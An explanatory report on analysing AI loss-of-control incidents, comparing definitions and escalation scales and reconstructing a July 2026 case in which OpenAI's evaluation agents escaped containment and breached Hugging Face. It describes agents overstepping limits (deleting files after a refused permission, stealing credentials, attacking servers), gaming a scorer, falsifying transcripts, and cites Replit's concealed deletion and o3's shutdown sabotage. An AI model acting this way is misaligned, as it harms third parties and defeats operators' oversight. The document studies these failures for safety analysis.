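# Tracing how an AI loss of control could turn from possible harm into actual harm

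## What separates a possible harm from an actual one

An AI loss of control is, roughly, a situation in which an AI system acts outside the limits its operators set and they cannot readily prevent or reverse what it does. Analysts who study how this could injure people or destroy property start from records of real incidents and reason towards worse events that have not occurred. They need to distinguish events that already count as harm from those that only could have led to it, but published sources differ on where to draw that line.

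In an invented case, a software company uses a coding agent, an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by running commands and editing files, to tidy one of its projects. At 14:02 the agent requests permission to delete a folder of test data, and the software that manages permissions denies the request. At 14:05 the agent deletes the folder another way. An engineer notices at 14:45, stops the agent, and by 15:20 has restored every file from a backup. Nobody outside the company is affected, and the engineer loses part of an afternoon.

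### Hazards, incidents and near misses

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, has proposed a vocabulary for events like this one. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these harms:

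- injury to people or damage to their health, including their mental health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of the laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead to" an incident. The definitions of hazard and incident list the same harms and differ only in whether the event caused the harm (realised harm) or could have caused it but did not. A near miss is an unplanned event that caused no loss but could have under slightly different conditions. Perset and Aranda count near misses as hazards, along with risky features of a system's design, training or operating context.

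A strict reader of the OECD's scheme could call the coding agent's deletion an incident that began at 14:05 and ended at 15:20, although it looks at first like a near miss. Perset and Aranda include financial harm under harm to property and set no minimum sum, so the cost of an engineer's afternoon could count. *Name it to tame it*, an OECD web page that explains the definitions, also lists reversibility among the dimensions of harm, alongside scale and potential to recur. That suggests that a harm somebody later undoes is still a harm, only a milder one. The OECD leaves each jurisdiction to decide how much to cover, and laws that require companies to report incidents have their own triggers.

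Safety engineers use "hazard" in another sense. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies a method from aviation and other high-hazard industries to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. In this method, a hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough, and a loss is any harm, damage or cost that the system's stakeholders find unacceptable. In the invented case, the hazard is that the agent can delete files after a refusal. This was true before 14:02 and is still true after 15:20, because restoring the files did not close the second route. The engineers' sense is more helpful for working out how things could have gone worse, since it picks out a condition that will be there next time. It also makes the boundary between possible and actual harm depend on whose losses count. Mylius's list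 of losses for an AI company includes lost research productivity, and by that standard the company has already suffered a small loss.

### Competing definitions of loss of control

Unlike the OECD's definitions, definitions of loss of control depend on whether anyone was in control. They vary a good deal in how much has to go wrong before the term applies.

The narrowest definition of loss of control in common use comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of the evidence on general-purpose AI. It limits the term to scenarios in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". It explicitly distinguishes these scenarios from present-day systems that produce outputs their developers or users did not want. An earlier edition used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", which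 *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps. An incident can meet the older definition but not the newer one, since operators may see no path for an hour and then find an easy one. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, adopts the newer wording but treats extremely costly and impossible recovery separately, because the first calls for a response plan, while prevention is the only option for the second.

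*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a paper for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, describes loss of control as a hypothetical state in which a system has diverged so far from its authorised constraints that the operator can no longer "prevent, constrain, or revert" unwanted outcomes. The paper's web page opens with a shorter definition, a state in which an AI system "diverges from authorized constraints". This is far broader, because it doesn't require that the operator be unable to prevent or reverse those outcomes. A bill introduced in the United States Senate in September 2025 is about as broad. According to the paper, it covers a system that acts against human instructions or beyond its intended scope.

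Francesca Gomez, who writes on AI risk, considers losing control of an AI system a psychological harm in itself, which people have reason to prevent whatever else follows. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) report her view in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. They contrast it with the more common position that loss of control puts a system into a hazardous state, from which harm may or may not come. They also quote the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The word "reliably" is important here because the engineer could shut the coding agent down, but the refusal at 14:02 had failed to direct it.

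Applied to the invented case, and to a variant of it in which the company has no backup, the main definitions give these results:

| Definition | What has to happen | Files restored | No backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Security and Technology, short version | The agent leaves its authorised constraints | Loss of control at 14:05 | Loss of control at 14:05 |
| Gomez's view, as Barrett and colleagues report it | People lose control, by whichever definition one adopts | Realised harm at 14:05 if the short version applies | The same |
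| Perset and Aranda | Someone suffers a listed harm | Near miss, or a very small incident if the engineer's time counts | Incident |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, full version | The operator cannot prevent, constrain or revert the outcome | No loss of control | Arguable: the engineer can stop the agent but cannot recover the files |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Regaining control is extremely costly or impossible | No loss of control | No loss of control |

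Depending on the definition, possible harm becomes actual at the first unauthorised effect, when somebody is harmed, or when control cannot be regained. These do not always happen in that order. An agent could permanently delete a hospital's records and still be under control in the Safety Report's sense, because staff can switch it off. A system could also escape everyone's control before it had hurt anyone, which the OECD would call a hazard. An analyst can start work without settling the terminology by recording separately when each of these events happened, or "never" if it did not.

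Gomez's view is harder to accommodate because it depends on first deciding when control is lost. Under the short version, every command that an agent works around becomes realised harm, and hardly any unauthorised act counts as only a possible harm. The view is much more plausible under the Safety Report's definition, where people have lost something of great value even if the system never uses its freedom to injure them. It also has some support in practice. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), a hazard analysis from the standpoint of AI developers and their executives, lists the loss of human control over a company's infrastructure or codebase as a loss in its own right, alongside lost revenue and reputation. But tracing escalation requires explaining how lost control leads to injury or damage, and that step is easy to overlook if lost control already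 counts as harm.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, trace part of the disagreement to the lack of a definition of control. They propose that control is the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Control in this sense always belongs to someone and exists at some level, so a statement that "control was lost" is incomplete unless it specifies who lost control of what. The engineer, for example, lost control of a folder for forty minutes, while the company kept control of the project.

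Definitions also differ in what they require of the AI system. In an active loss of control, the system behaves in ways that undermine human control, intentionally or not. In a passive one, people stop exercising meaningful oversight, for instance because they have come to rely on the system for their decisions. The coding agent's deletion is a tiny example of the active kind. If the engineer had habitually approved requests without reading them, and had approved this one, the loss would have been passive and the agent would have broken no rule. The Safety Report's chapter on loss of control covers only active cases, while the Singapore Consensus includes both. The choice of definition matters for anyone who works from dated records, because a slow decline in attention, unlike a refusal or a deletion, usually leaves no timestamp.

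There is little agreement on these points. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed existing definitions of loss of control, looking for one that policymakers could apply, and found that they differ in several ways. According to a summary of that work in Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers*, some definitions implicitly include failures that current systems already show, while others implicitly cover only highly advanced or superintelligent AI. The Playbook grades loss of control by degree, as several later scales do.

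### From what happened to what could happen

A chronology is a dated, sourced record of an incident's events in the order they occurred. The times given for the coding agent are a very short chronology. A scenario is a sequence of events that could happen but hasn't, such as the same deletion on a project whose backups had failed unnoticed a month before. A forecast is an estimate of how likely something is, usually by some date, for example that one in two hundred such deletions next year will destroy data permanently. The Safety Report lists scenario planning and forecasting as separate methods for identifying risks. Scenario planning involves developing plausible futures and analysing how risks would materialise in them, while forecasting uses past and present data to predict events or trends.

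A chronology, a forecast and a scenario can also go wrong in different ways. The chronology is wrong if the deletion happened at 13:50 and not at the time it lists. We can judge a forecaster's probabilities once there are enough outcomes to compare them with. A scenario is by far the hardest of the three to check, because it may have been sound even if it never comes true.

To get from a chronology to either of the others, an analyst has to infer what could happen in one case from what happened in other cases. If she concludes that the agent would have permanently destroyed the data on a project without backups, she is assuming that it would have reacted to a refusal in the same way there, that a second route to the files would have been open, and that nobody would have stepped in before the deletion. The chronology supports these assumptions only for the project it describes.

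The Safety Report names three factors that a loss of control would need: sufficient capability, a propensity to use it in harmful ways, and a deployment environment that gives the system access and opportunity. Each incident shows one mixture of these factors, and the next system may have a different one. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) tries to separate an agent's disposition from what it calls the environment's yield. The environment yielded in twenty of the twenty-two cases in its incident record. Weak environments may explain most of what has gone wrong so far, but the count could also reflect which cases get reported, since an attempt that a well-secured environment blocks is less likely to be reported.

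Two things make the inference especially hard for AI. The first is that nobody has documented a severe case, meaning a loss of control in the Safety Report's sense. The report, published in February 2026, calls such scenarios hypothesised and judges that current systems lack the capabilities for them. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues wrote in the same month that hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control did not yet exist. The incident record has grown since then, but only with examples of the early steps. There is still no example of the late steps, in which operators try to regain control and fail, so an analyst cannot count how often the early steps lead to them or compare her account of them with a real case. Chin and colleagues use a broader definition, under which people can lose varying degrees of control through AI behaviour far below superintelligence and the potential for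 such losses has existed for a long time. That definition could supply more cases, but the additional ones would be milder, and how much they reveal about severe ones is in doubt.

The other difficulty is that AI systems change quickly, so an incident can end for reasons that soon stop applying. According to the Safety Report, the length of task that agents can carry out on their own has doubled every seven months on average since 2019. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), from the research organisation METR, puts the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. The Safety Report describes agents that lose track of their progress on long tasks and fail to adapt to unexpected obstacles. If an agent stopped in a past incident because it got lost, its successor may not stop at the same place. Revoking access is more likely to work again if that is how an engineer stopped the earlier agent, provided that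 somebody notices in time.

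## Reconstructing an incident in order: the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack software when hundreds of them got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Over about two and a half days, they copied credentials, private data and source code. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July without knowing whose they were, and OpenAI took another week to discover that they were its own. Hugging Face, OpenAI and a team of outside investigators have since published accounts based on partly different records, so the intrusion is a good case for showing how to build a chronology.

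### Building the record

The analyst first has to decide what counts as one event. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's technical timeline, in which the company grouped about 17,600 recovered agent actions into about 6,280 clusters. OpenAI's technical incident report of August 2026 lists about seventy key events between 20 April and 20 July. Small units are good for measuring pace. For example, noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives 1,135 actions for 10 July and 7,677 for 11 July. Larger units make it easier to see which step made the next one possible. For tracing escalation, a sensible unit is any change in what the agents can reach or in what people know about it, such as entry to a new system, an alert, or a decision by staff.

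This reconstruction draws on three reports. Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, while it was still assessing the damage. OpenAI's report followed on 26 August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) the same day, after spending six days at OpenAI's offices on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They had about 1,300 transcripts, which include the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked, and a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent each other.

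OpenAI and the outside investigators both say that an agent found working Hugging Face credentials at about 09:40 on 10 July, but both relied on OpenAI's logs, so their agreement adds little support. The end of the intrusion is better supported because the accounts rest on different data. Hugging Face reports cutting off access on 13 July, and OpenAI's transcripts show agents discovering that day that their stolen credentials no longer worked.

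Each event then needs three dates: when it happened, when someone detected it, and when someone disclosed it. For the first breach of Hugging Face, these are 11 July, 13 July at the latest, and 16 July. The time from occurrence to detection is how long the agents could act unobserved. The time from detection to disclosure is how long outsiders lacked the information, which matters when asking whether they could have helped. An analyst who keeps only one date can also get the order of events wrong. OpenAI's agents were passing each other unauthorised messages in May, but the company first described this in a conference talk on 5 August, so a list sorted by disclosure would put these early signs after the attack. When nobody knows at first who was responsible, the date of attribution is worth recording too.

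The analyst also grades the evidence for each entry. A simple scale is enough for this case:

- A: a public document shows it, or two organisations hold separate records of it;
- B: one organisation has records of it from the time;
- C: someone estimated or reconstructed it afterwards;
- D: someone inferred it, as with a motive or a cause.

An event and its time can have different grades. Both companies report that agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, but only OpenAI gives the minute this happened. Many of the times in Wijk and colleagues get a C because their transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. They reconstructed those times and checked their method against twenty exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

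A gap in the evidence should have its own entry, or readers may take it for a period in which nothing happened. OpenAI's list has nothing between 09:16 on 13 July and 12:03 on 19 July, but the investigators noticed a later group of agents using the same message board after 13 July, outside the dates they had agreed to study. Counts need similar care. Hugging Face's count of 17,600 actions comes from logs on a server that the agents used as a base, and it starts two days before the first breach, so many of the actions were not aimed at Hugging Face.

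Finally, the analyst separates what someone observed from what they inferred. By 16 July, Hugging Face had observed thousands of automated actions from a swarm of short-lived environments. It inferred that the model behind them was either a commercial one whose safeguards somebody had broken or an openly available one without restrictions. Both inferences were wrong, but the observations remained valid. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) presented the breach as one of the first cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack. Anyone classifying it that day would probably have called it criminal misuse. It was recognised as a loss-of-control case only when OpenAI identified the agents. Dubach recommends in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that every correction be dated, so that readers can see what each organisation knew and when.

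### From the evaluation to containment

OpenAI's agents could download software from an internal package store that they all shared. On 12 May an agent in training left a note there asking for a file it needed, and others soon found such notes and added their own. By 26 May agents had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed some of this around the same time. On 26 June agents taking a hacking test gained administrator access to the store. An alert the next day led responders to the activity, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. Heavy traffic from agents made the store unavailable late on 4 July. Responders then found the compromise, replaced the store with a fresh copy, and let hacking tests resume on 7 July.

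The test that followed, ExploitGym, asks an agent to attack a program through one particular flaw and retrieve hidden data as proof. Its creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs cannot be beaten this way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposedly isolated from the others, and switched off their usual safeguards against hacking to measure their full ability. About 95 per cent of the agents that joined the attack ran on an unreleased research model trained for persistence and teamwork. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

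In the table, the times marked "about" come from Wijk and colleagues, the time of the last recovered action comes from Hugging Face, and the rest come from OpenAI.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Distance from first breach | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 July, about 21:00 | The first agents start work | 3 days 8 hours before | B |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the public internet | 3 days 5 hours before | B |
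| 8 July, about 23:00 | An agent posts the first message on the main message board; within three hours 53 agents have posted 1,188 | 2 days 6 hours before | C |
| 9 July, 08:30 | Agents run code on a server rented by a customer of Modal, a cloud company | 1 day 20 hours before | B |
| 10 July, 09:41 | An agent finds Hugging Face credentials exposed online and shares them | 19 hours before | B |
| 11 July, 04:38 | An agent extracts internal data from a Hugging Face server | First breach | B |
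| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run commands on a Hugging Face server; roughly 700 agents take part in the attack | 11 hours after | A for the event, B for the time |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | A large share of the agents stop at once | 21 hours after | C |
| 13 July, 00:50 | Agents copy private source code | 1 day 20 hours after | B |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts the agents out; last recovered action at 14:14 | 2 days 10 hours after | A |
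| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | 5 days after | A |
| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert at OpenAI flags unusual activity on its own systems | 8 days 7 hours after | B |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI starts to stop the test | 8 days 13 hours after | B |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion | 9 days after | B |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | 10 days after | A |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down the last running version of the research model's family | 18 days after | B |

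By the end of 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board. Hugging Face detected the intrusion within 58 hours, if the last recovered action in the intrusion marks the moment Hugging Face shut the agents out. OpenAI took more than eight days to see any sign of trouble, and the alert it then received was about agents attacking its own infrastructure, not the Hugging Face intrusion. In the five and a half hours between that alert and the first steps to stop the test, agents read 956 stored secrets and took full control of one of OpenAI's machines.

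The intrusion was traced to OpenAI almost by accident. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion affected its data. Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*), and it recognised the name of an OpenAI server from its own investigation. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone after 13 July, the link might have taken much longer to find.

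The most important gap in the record is the cause of the mass stop on 12 July. Every agent that the investigators identified as a main coordinator of the attack had ended by then, probably because some outside process killed them, but the investigators do not know which one. Activity on the message board had therefore fallen a long way before Hugging Face acted, so the company's defenders do not deserve all the credit for ending the attack. Having fewer agents did not make the attack less harmful, because those still running copied the source code almost a day later.

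### When the harm became real

The definitions in the previous section put the start of actual harm, or of lost control, at different points in this sequence:

| Definition | When it applies | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Institute for Security and Technology, short version | 8 July, 00:06 | Agents that OpenAI meant to keep offline reach the internet |
| Gomez's view, combined with that version | 8 July, 00:06 | Losing control is itself the harm |
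| Perset and Aranda | 11 July, 04:38, or 9 July on a strict reading | Agents take Hugging Face's data; two days earlier they had used a stranger's rented server |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, full version | Arguable, from 11 July | Nobody can take back data that agents have copied, though OpenAI could have ended the test |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Never | OpenAI could still stop the agents, and did so once it knew |

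These times assume that the chronology starts on 7 July. If it starts in the spring, the two earliest times move back to May. A strict reader of the OECD's scheme could then also count the outage of 4 July as an incident, because OpenAI's staff lost time to it. Chin and colleagues' question of who lost control of what also has more than one answer. OpenAI lost control of its agents on 8 July, and Hugging Face lost control of some of its servers on 11 July but recovered first.

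OpenAI reports that agents ran code in 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of its machines, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took a 731-megabyte private benchmark file. Hugging Face had to rebuild servers and replace credentials, and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform. In the OECD's terms, the harm was mostly to property, with a possible breach of intellectual property rights.

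Three events belong in the chronology as near misses because they could have added to the harm the incident had already caused, but did not. On 13 July, agents proposed a change to one of Hugging Face's private code repositories, but the proposal closed before the change entered any working product. Agents also replaced a trusted item in OpenAI's package store with their own version, though OpenAI found no evidence that anything ran it. One agent discovered that it could delete or restart Hugging Face's machines and wrote that it should hold back because of the ethical risk.

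### Where the accounts disagree

The most important disagreement is about the agents' goal. Hugging Face, in the technical timeline Schneier quotes, describes the intrusion as "an attempt to cheat the evaluation" by stealing the test solutions, but acknowledges that this is an inference. OpenAI also says the agents looked for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues conclude that most of the agents were trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

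The attack on Hugging Face seems to have happened largely because the agents misjudged how OpenAI would grade their work, and the investigators make a strong argument for this. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any task, so they had little need to steal it. They didn't submit these answers because they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any answer not obtained through the specified flaw. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the answer it already had.

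The numbers are less decisive. The investigators had AI models classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The models tagged 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or in records of other agents' attempts. Asked for a single main motive, they chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely, and they note that the motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent could study other agents' attempts for clues about scoring. The claim that the scorer mattered most is plausible but still a grade D entry. Whether it is true affects what to expect next time. Hiding the answers should help if agents want answers, but agents that want to understand the scoring may go wherever they expect to find evidence of it.

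Accounts also differ on whether the agents knew they were doing wrong. On 29 July, Fortune (2026) suggested that the agents may not have thought of their actions as cheating, and quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The transcripts support his point about destruction but not the suggestion about cheating. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another decided the activity was malicious and stayed out of it, but very few others did the same.

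The investigators also found that about 7 per cent of the agents had altered what their transcripts showed, so that a command or its output appeared different from the real one. All the cases they found were small and obvious tests. But OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements can be true if those logs and the investigators' transcripts are separate records. If they are the same records, one statement is wrong, and an analyst should find out which before relying on any single transcript.

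Smaller differences between the two accounts can come from definitions. OpenAI dates the first entry on the new message board to 16:01 on 8 July, seven hours before the message that the investigators count as the first. The agent that founded the main board spent about seven hours making test entries before it wrote anything meant for others, so OpenAI may be counting the earliest test. Other discrepancies have no such explanation. For example, OpenAI counts fourteen credentials in the discovery of 10 July, while the investigators count two.

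### What the sources can hide

Nearly everything known about the agents' side of the intrusion comes from logs that OpenAI holds. The company supplied the data and decided which questions and dates the outside investigators would cover. It could remove non-public information from their report, and it limited direct quotations of agents' reasoning to thirty. The investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They also admit that they made some drafting decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

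OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, picked by searching for signs of the intrusion, and later added 1,196 from a broader search. The investigators revised their report substantially as the data grew. Until the last visit, they mistook one agent's name for that of a project phase. Some questions were outside their remit, including whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, so they could not test OpenAI's description of it as an outlier caused by a rare combination of events. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* objected to the terms of access and wanted an investigator as independent as the NTSB, the American agency that examines transport accidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR itself wants investigators to go further and trace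 misbehaviour back to particular training runs, which could take weeks or months.

Another weakness is that many transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and accepting the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case it did not make clear that an agent had behaved deceptively. They saw no sign that it lied to them but could not rule this out.

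An agent's written reasoning is also weaker evidence of motive than it appears, because the transcript shows what the agent wrote before it acted, but we can only infer whether that reasoning led to the action. OpenAI found patterns that suggest causes that could have influenced agents without appearing in their reasoning. Its models have never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Agents with more room to reason were more likely to join the board. During training, the research model had also earned rewards for getting around obstacles by unintended means, and it did so more often as one of its training runs went on. An agent that writes that it is helping its peers may be acting on a habit formed in training rather than for the reason it gives.

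Early signs are hard to judge fairly once the outcome is known. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several, and the company agrees that, with hindsight, some could have led to an earlier response. The 27 June alert looks like the clearest. Responders had connected the activity with both the test and an improvised message board, but a week later incident-response leaders had still not grasped the board's importance. An analyst assessing the decision to let the test continue would need to know how many similar alerts the same staff had handled that month and how many had turned out to be harmless. The chronology should therefore record what the staff knew on 27 June separately from what investigators learned in August.

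## Scales that divide a loss of control into stages

To compare incidents, or to judge how far one of them got, analysts sort events into stages on a scale from normal operation to severe loss of control. A chronology is less useful for this because most of its entries describe details that no other incident shares.

On a useful scale, each stage is worse than the one before it or closer to disaster. Each stage also needs an entry test that someone could apply at the time, such as "the agent has used a password nobody gave it" rather than "the agent has become dangerous." The scale's designers should specify whether events can skip a stage or return to an earlier one. A responder who believes that stage 3 always comes before stage 4 may think she has more time than she does.

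Good tests for when a stage begins are hard to write because loss of control is fully observable only afterwards, when people can no longer reliably contain the system or shut it down, as *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) points out. Tests for earlier stages therefore have to rely on warning signs. The same paper argues that existing studies don't establish which combination of signs would show that a system is approaching loss of control, and which would show only that it failed a particular test.

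Three scales published between November 2025 and May 2026 deal with this problem differently, partly because they grade different things. The Institute for Security and Technology grades the evidence that AI systems are becoming harder to control, Apollo Research grades the harm a loss of control would cause, and Gruetzemacher grades how drastic a response an incident would justify.

### The Institute for Security and Technology's warning levels

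American intelligence agencies developed "indications and warning" during the Cold War to anticipate threats such as missile launches and troop deployments. Analysts list in advance what an enemy would probably do before attacking, then watch for those things. An indicator is an item on the list, and an indication is evidence that it is happening. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues apply the method to AI, drawing on four closed meetings with AI companies, researchers and policy experts in 2025, follow-up interviews and two crisis exercises. They propose seven indicators:

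- scheming, in which a system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend while appearing to comply;
- manipulation, such as exploiting vulnerable users or weak oversight;
- deception, which means creating false beliefs in people by misstating or omitting information;
- self-preservation, or avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement;
- unauthorised resource acquisition, such as obtaining access or permissions beyond those its operators granted;
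- goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues a goal that gave the right results in training but gives wrong ones elsewhere;
- model and behaviour drift, a gradual loss of safety properties as people use and update a system.

Goal misgeneralisation is the least obvious of these. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent on a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin to the middle, the agent ran past it to the right-hand end. It had learned to go right, which in training had looked the same as learning to collect the coin.

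Some indicators are much easier to observe than others. Unauthorised resource acquisition can show up as unexpected network connections or unusual permission requests. Identifying scheming requires judging what a system is covertly trying to do. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues suggest looking for gaps in the system's written reasoning and for invented justifications, but either could have an innocent cause. On the evidence scale used for the July chronology, a logged connection would usually be rated A or B, and scheming would nearly always be rated D.

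The indicators feed into six colour-coded levels:

| Level | Name | Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (white) | Baseline | No indications in research, testing or real use |
| 1 (green) | Low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 (yellow) | Medium | Several research findings point to the same indicator, or isolated incidents occur in real use; the behaviour is still sporadic |
| 3 (orange) | High | Several real-world incidents show a consistent pattern; two or more indicators occur together in the same system or context; or once-sporadic behaviour becomes more frequent, sophisticated or coordinated |
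| 4 (red) | Severe | Widespread real-world incidents; three or more indicators in a single case; evidence of strategic concealment; measurable harm. Alternatively, systems can operate outside their intended limits and actively undermine safety mechanisms |
| 5 (black) | Emergency | Control mechanisms are fundamentally compromised, corrections fail, and harm occurs at scale. Alternatively, a system has pursued misaligned objectives on its own, with effects that cascade through connected systems or critical infrastructure |

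The lowest levels are fairly easy to apply. In an experiment by Palisade Research, for example, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. That is an indication of self-preservation, and if it were the only evidence, the level would be 1.

Real incidents are harder to place. In 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change anything, despite repeated instructions to leave it alone. According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, the agent then created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide the deletion and falsely claimed that nobody could undo it. They classify this as deception, self-preservation and scheming, but also call the event isolated and quickly contained. An isolated incident belongs at Level 2, but this one also involved concealment, measurable harm and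 three indicators in one case, which are all criteria for Level 4. The paper separates these criteria with semicolons and does not specify whether a case has to meet all of them. The Replit incident stays at Level 2 if it does, because such incidents were not widespread, but reaches Level 4 and justifies a red warning if one criterion is enough.

The ambiguity arises because the criteria combine two kinds of scale. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues modelled them on the British terrorism threat level, the American military's DEFCON system and the World Health Organization's pandemic phases, which all describe a general state of affairs. They also drew on an American scheme for rating individual cyber incidents. The criteria include both "widespread incidents", which describes the state of the world, and "three or more indicators in a single case", which describes one event.

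Counting indicators also overstates the evidence, because their definitions overlap. An agent that hides a mistake so that nobody will switch it off has arguably schemed, deceived and tried to preserve itself. That single act would meet the three-indicator criterion without being any worse than one that fit only one definition. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not say which level the world has reached, which they consider outside the scope of their research.

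### Apollo Research's three degrees

Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) starts from the outcomes people fear and works backwards to a definition. It reviews 130 works from universities, think tanks and governments and applies three filters to them.

They first kept passages that contained a scenario, meaning either a detailed story of the events leading to an outcome or a detailed logical argument for how an AI system could cause it. They then kept the 40 scenarios that could reasonably fit at least one of four definitions of loss of control, from the EU's code of practice, the United States Senate bill, the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus. Finally, they kept the 12 that were concrete enough for them to estimate what the outcome would cost. Four of these end in human extinction, two in engineered pandemics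 and two in the disruption of critical infrastructure. The other four involve a war, a cybersecurity incident, economic disruption and the manipulation of people.

Stix and colleagues wanted to grade these scenarios by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, both by keeping the AI system from doing more damage and by halting whatever process it has already set off. They used economic cost as a stand-in for both, on the grounds that worse disasters cost more and that disasters which take longer to stop also cost more. For about half the scenarios they found an existing estimate for a similar disaster, and for the rest they made their own rough calculations. They converted each cost to a score between 0 and 100:

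score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

A cost of one dollar scores 0 and a cost of $550 trillion scores 100. The scale is logarithmic, so a tenfold increase in cost adds about seven points. The least costly of the 12 scenarios, at about $30 billion, scores 71.

They then divided the scale into three degrees:

- **Deviation** covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience but are fairly easy to contain, with a cost below $1.4 billion, or a score of 62. None of the 12 scenarios falls here.
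- **Bounded loss of control** covers events that do great damage and are difficult but possible to contain. Eight scenarios fall here. In one of them, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl until people take the systems offline.
- **Strict loss of control** covers events that are maximally severe and permanent, such as human extinction. The remaining four scenarios fall here.

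The $1.4 billion boundary comes from a 2011 American government assessment, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. Stix and colleagues adjusted that figure for inflation. The same assessment set a threshold of only $100 million for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. None of the 12 scenarios costs less than about $30 billion, so any boundary below that would have sorted them the same way. The $1.4 billion figure is therefore a policy choice that is consistent with the scenarios but gets no particular support from them. The upper boundary has an even weaker basis, because Stix and colleagues found no agreed figure for an existential catastrophe and drew the line only as an illustration.

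Stix and colleagues conclude that "loss of control" should not cover events below the lower boundary, which excludes everything that AI systems have done so far. They place the Replit deletion under Deviation, along with a case in which OpenAI's Operator agent bought something when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. This restriction is useful in practice because officials may stop listening if they hear "loss of control" every time an agent deletes some files. But the review is weak evidence that small events differ in kind from large ones, because people who write detailed scenarios about advanced AI seldom end them with a small accident. The review's filters also shaped the result. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that extinction may be overrepresented because its cost is unusually easy to calculate, and they excluded scenarios in which people gradually lose power to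 AI, judging the outcome too uncertain.

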